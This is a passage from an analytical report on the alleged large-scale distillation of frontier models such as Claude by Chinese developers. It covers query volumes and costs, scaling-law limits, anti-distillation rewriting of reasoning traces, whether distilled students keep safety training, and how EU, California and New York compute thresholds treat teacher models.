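The volume is very large for fine-tuning. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times the roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its six distilled students, and 11 times the largest OpenThoughts dataset. Even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek outnumber the 114,000 examples in an earlier OpenThoughts dataset.

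A complete example may take several exchanges, however. An agent that writes software may call the model dozens of times for one task. At 50 calls per task, 13 million exchanges would cover only 260,000 tasks. A developer would also discard some of the answers and may have used others only to test its own models.

Token counts can also understate the value of a query. When Claude grades a student model's answer, it may output only a single number, but the developer can use that number as a reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says some campaigns aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A good task can produce many training examples, because the student can attempt it repeatedly.

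### The case that copying saves most of the cost

The strongest argument that copying matters is that it lets a rival skip work the original developer had to do. Before a leading developer can train a model to use software tools well, it has to find out which tasks are worth training on, pay experts to write or check examples, and run reinforcement learning that may fail. The trained model's answers contain the results of all this work. Anthropic says competitors can acquire capabilities by training on such answers in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

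The queries themselves are probably cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million output tokens, 90 billion tokens would cost $1.35 million, and even 450 billion would cost less than $7 million. These figures exclude the charge for input tokens, which can be considerable in long coding sessions.

Low prices matter for export controls because a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can instead pay for answers generated on a provider's chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, since a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times. DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model suggests how much compute a teacher can replace.

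The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that copying also bypasses the protections companies have built for their models' parameters, since a copier never needs the parameters. It adds that once one Chinese developer has trained a model on American outputs, others can freely distil from that model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

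### The case that it is one ingredient

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, considers the evidence of distillation strong and accepts that it helps, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow closely. She says it mainly supplies training data and cannot be used to steal a whole model.

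The volume calculation supports her last point. A copier still has to pretrain a base model, and the queried text is too small to replace much of that training. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on all 90 billion tokens as well as its own corpus, at the same speed, it would have added about 17,000 GPU hours to the 2.79 million it used. Almost all the compute goes into the base model, and the teacher doesn't help with that part unless the copier also distils during pretraining.

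Export controls on chips would limit copying mainly by restricting how good a base model the copier can build and how much reinforcement learning it can do afterwards, because fine-tuning on the documented volume of data takes few chips. This qualifies one of Anthropic's arguments for the controls, which is that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits copying as well as ordinary training.

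Nobody appears to have published a numerical estimate of how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Benchmark scores cannot supply one because, as SCSP says, they cannot separate those developers' own advances from gains due to distillation. A chart in SCSP's report shows the US lead on a combined index of more than 50 benchmarks falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The lead was smallest only a few months after the start of the period that the advisory covers, and it grew while the alleged campaigns continued. This counts against the view that distillation is the main cause, but doesn't refute it, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the US developers were also speeding up.

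A developer could measure the effect of the queried answers by training the same base model with and without them. Only the accused companies could run that comparison on the models in dispute, and they have little reason to publish the results.

The advisory's complaint about DeepSeek's costs has the same problem. The agencies call the $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for queries, the omission may be small. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reports would cost about $4,500 at the price assumed above, though DeepSeek allegedly queried other companies' models as well. If they mean what the data would have cost to produce independently, the sum could be far larger, but it depends on what DeepSeek would have done without that data.

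### What the scaling laws can settle

A copier doesn't have to train the teacher, so it avoids the compute that made distillation a poor choice for a single student in the 2025 law. It pays for the teacher's answers with money instead of its own compute. This is close to the most favourable of the law's four ways of counting compute, in which the teacher adds none.

Even then the law sets a limit. Take a student of 12.6 billion parameters, the largest model in the study by Busbridge and colleagues, and train it from scratch on 90 billion tokens:

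| Training | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Supervised, 90 billion tokens | 2.01 |
| Distilled from the best possible teacher, 90 billion tokens | 1.89 |
| Supervised, 500 billion tokens | 1.89 |
| Supervised, 15 trillion tokens | 1.79 |

With the teacher, each token is as useful as five or six tokens of ordinary text, but the student still ends up well behind one trained on a full-sized corpus. The second row is an extrapolation, because the best teacher in this calculation has a loss of about 1.45, far below that of any teacher in the study. The qualitative result is more reliable, because under the law a student's size limits how low its loss can go, however good the teacher is.

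The law can't be used to predict how much a copier gains in practice. Busbridge and colleagues fitted it to students that started from random parameters, saw the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary and had at most 12.6 billion parameters. The disputed models are far larger, had already been pretrained, and learned from text instead of probabilities. The law also predicts loss on web pages, while the alleged campaigns targeted skills such as coding, where accuracy can change a lot even when loss barely changes.

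### Top choices and sampled text

The effect of training a student on a teacher's text instead of its probabilities depends on how the teacher selects each token. Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained only on the teacher's most likely token at each position became overconfident, giving their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justified.

In the example of the sleeping cat, such a student is trained only on "mat", so it learns to give that word a probability of 100%, although it is right only six times in ten. More data does not correct the error, because every new example has the same target.

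The student gets a different training signal when the teacher samples its words. The table shows how each possible word would change the scores of the half-trained student, which starts by giving the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3.

| Word the teacher writes | How often | Push on "mat" | Push on "sofa" | Push on "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 60% | +0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| sofa | 30% | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
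| roof | 10% | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Average | | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The average push is exactly what the student would have received from the teacher's full probabilities, so sampled text is unbiased but noisy. The push on "mat" has a standard deviation of 0.49, about five times its average. Reducing the typical error to 0.05 takes about 100 samples, while seeing the probabilities once gives the push with no error.

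Sampled answers give an unbiased signal of the model's probabilities only if the service samples from those probabilities unaltered and the copier keeps every answer. A low temperature shifts the text towards the model's most probable tokens. Keeping only correct solutions also biases the signal, though in a direction the copier wants.

Menon and colleagues, and later Xie and colleagues, explained the benefit of a teacher's probabilities by their lower noise compared with real text. Sampled text lacks this advantage because, like real text, it shows only one of several possible words at each position. A copier who sees only text must therefore benefit from its content, such as a worked solution to a problem that no web page explains. This is one reason to expect the 2025 law to transfer poorly to copying from text alone. On-policy distillation would provide a richer signal, but it needs the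 teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens. The copier could instead use the teacher to grade the student's answers, but one score for a whole answer provides less detail.

### Hiding and rewriting the reasoning

Providers of closed models commonly hide reasoning traces or show only a summary, which makes the models harder to copy but deprives users of information. The protection is limited, since condensing or omitting the traces lowered the students' scores by less than ten percentage points in two experiments described earlier.

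Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, tried to rewrite reasoning traces so that people could still follow them but students would learn less from them. Their method deletes remarks such as "hmm" and "wait", which cause large updates in training because students give them low probabilities. It also moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that lead to it. Human readers often find this order easier, but a student trained on it learns to state a result before working it out.

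A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrites the traces, adding about 4 percent to the compute of a large reasoning model such as R1. When Ding, Cui and colleagues asked 31 people to compare traces, most found the rewritten ones about as informative as the originals and preferred them to summaries.

Rewriting the traces had a consistent but moderate effect on students. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.17 percent on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.88 percent after training on the rewritten ones. If its base score was near the 26.7 percent that Cetin and colleagues list for a model of the same family and size, rewriting removed only about a quarter of the gain from training. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have tested their models differently. Someone copying the model might also use another model to restore the traces' original order.

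The September advisory recommends altering answers more selectively, by giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, different but correct lines of reasoning or a varied style, without telling them. According to SecureWorld, safety researchers and outside evaluators should know about any such change. SecureWorld also notes that providers have to distinguish distillers from companies that legitimately send millions of requests, and that honest customers may wonder whether they are getting worse answers. Toner expects many measures against distillation to catch legitimate users as well.

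Copying may also remove safety training. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In 2023, however, Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, including its refusals. Both claims can be true, because a student learns to refuse if its training data includes refusals, but a developer that wants only coding skills has no reason to collect them, and one that doesn't want them can delete them from the data.

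### Whether compute thresholds count the teacher

Some laws set a threshold of training compute above which a model needs extra oversight. A distilled model can fall below the threshold when its teacher is above it, so whether the student needs that oversight can depend on whether the teacher's compute is counted.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Under the Act's preamble, this total includes the compute used for generating synthetic data, pretraining and fine-tuning. On a natural reading, it includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers but not the compute used to train the teacher.

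Counting the compute used to generate the answers would add little to the total. A teacher with an assumed 100 billion active parameters uses about 1.8 × 10²² FLOPs to write 90 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the threshold. V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, so it would stay below the threshold even if the answers were counted. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it.

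California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention a teacher model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, regardless of the number of operations. A regulator can apply such a rule only if it knows which teacher the developer used, and a company that secretly copied a rival's model would be the least likely to disclose this.
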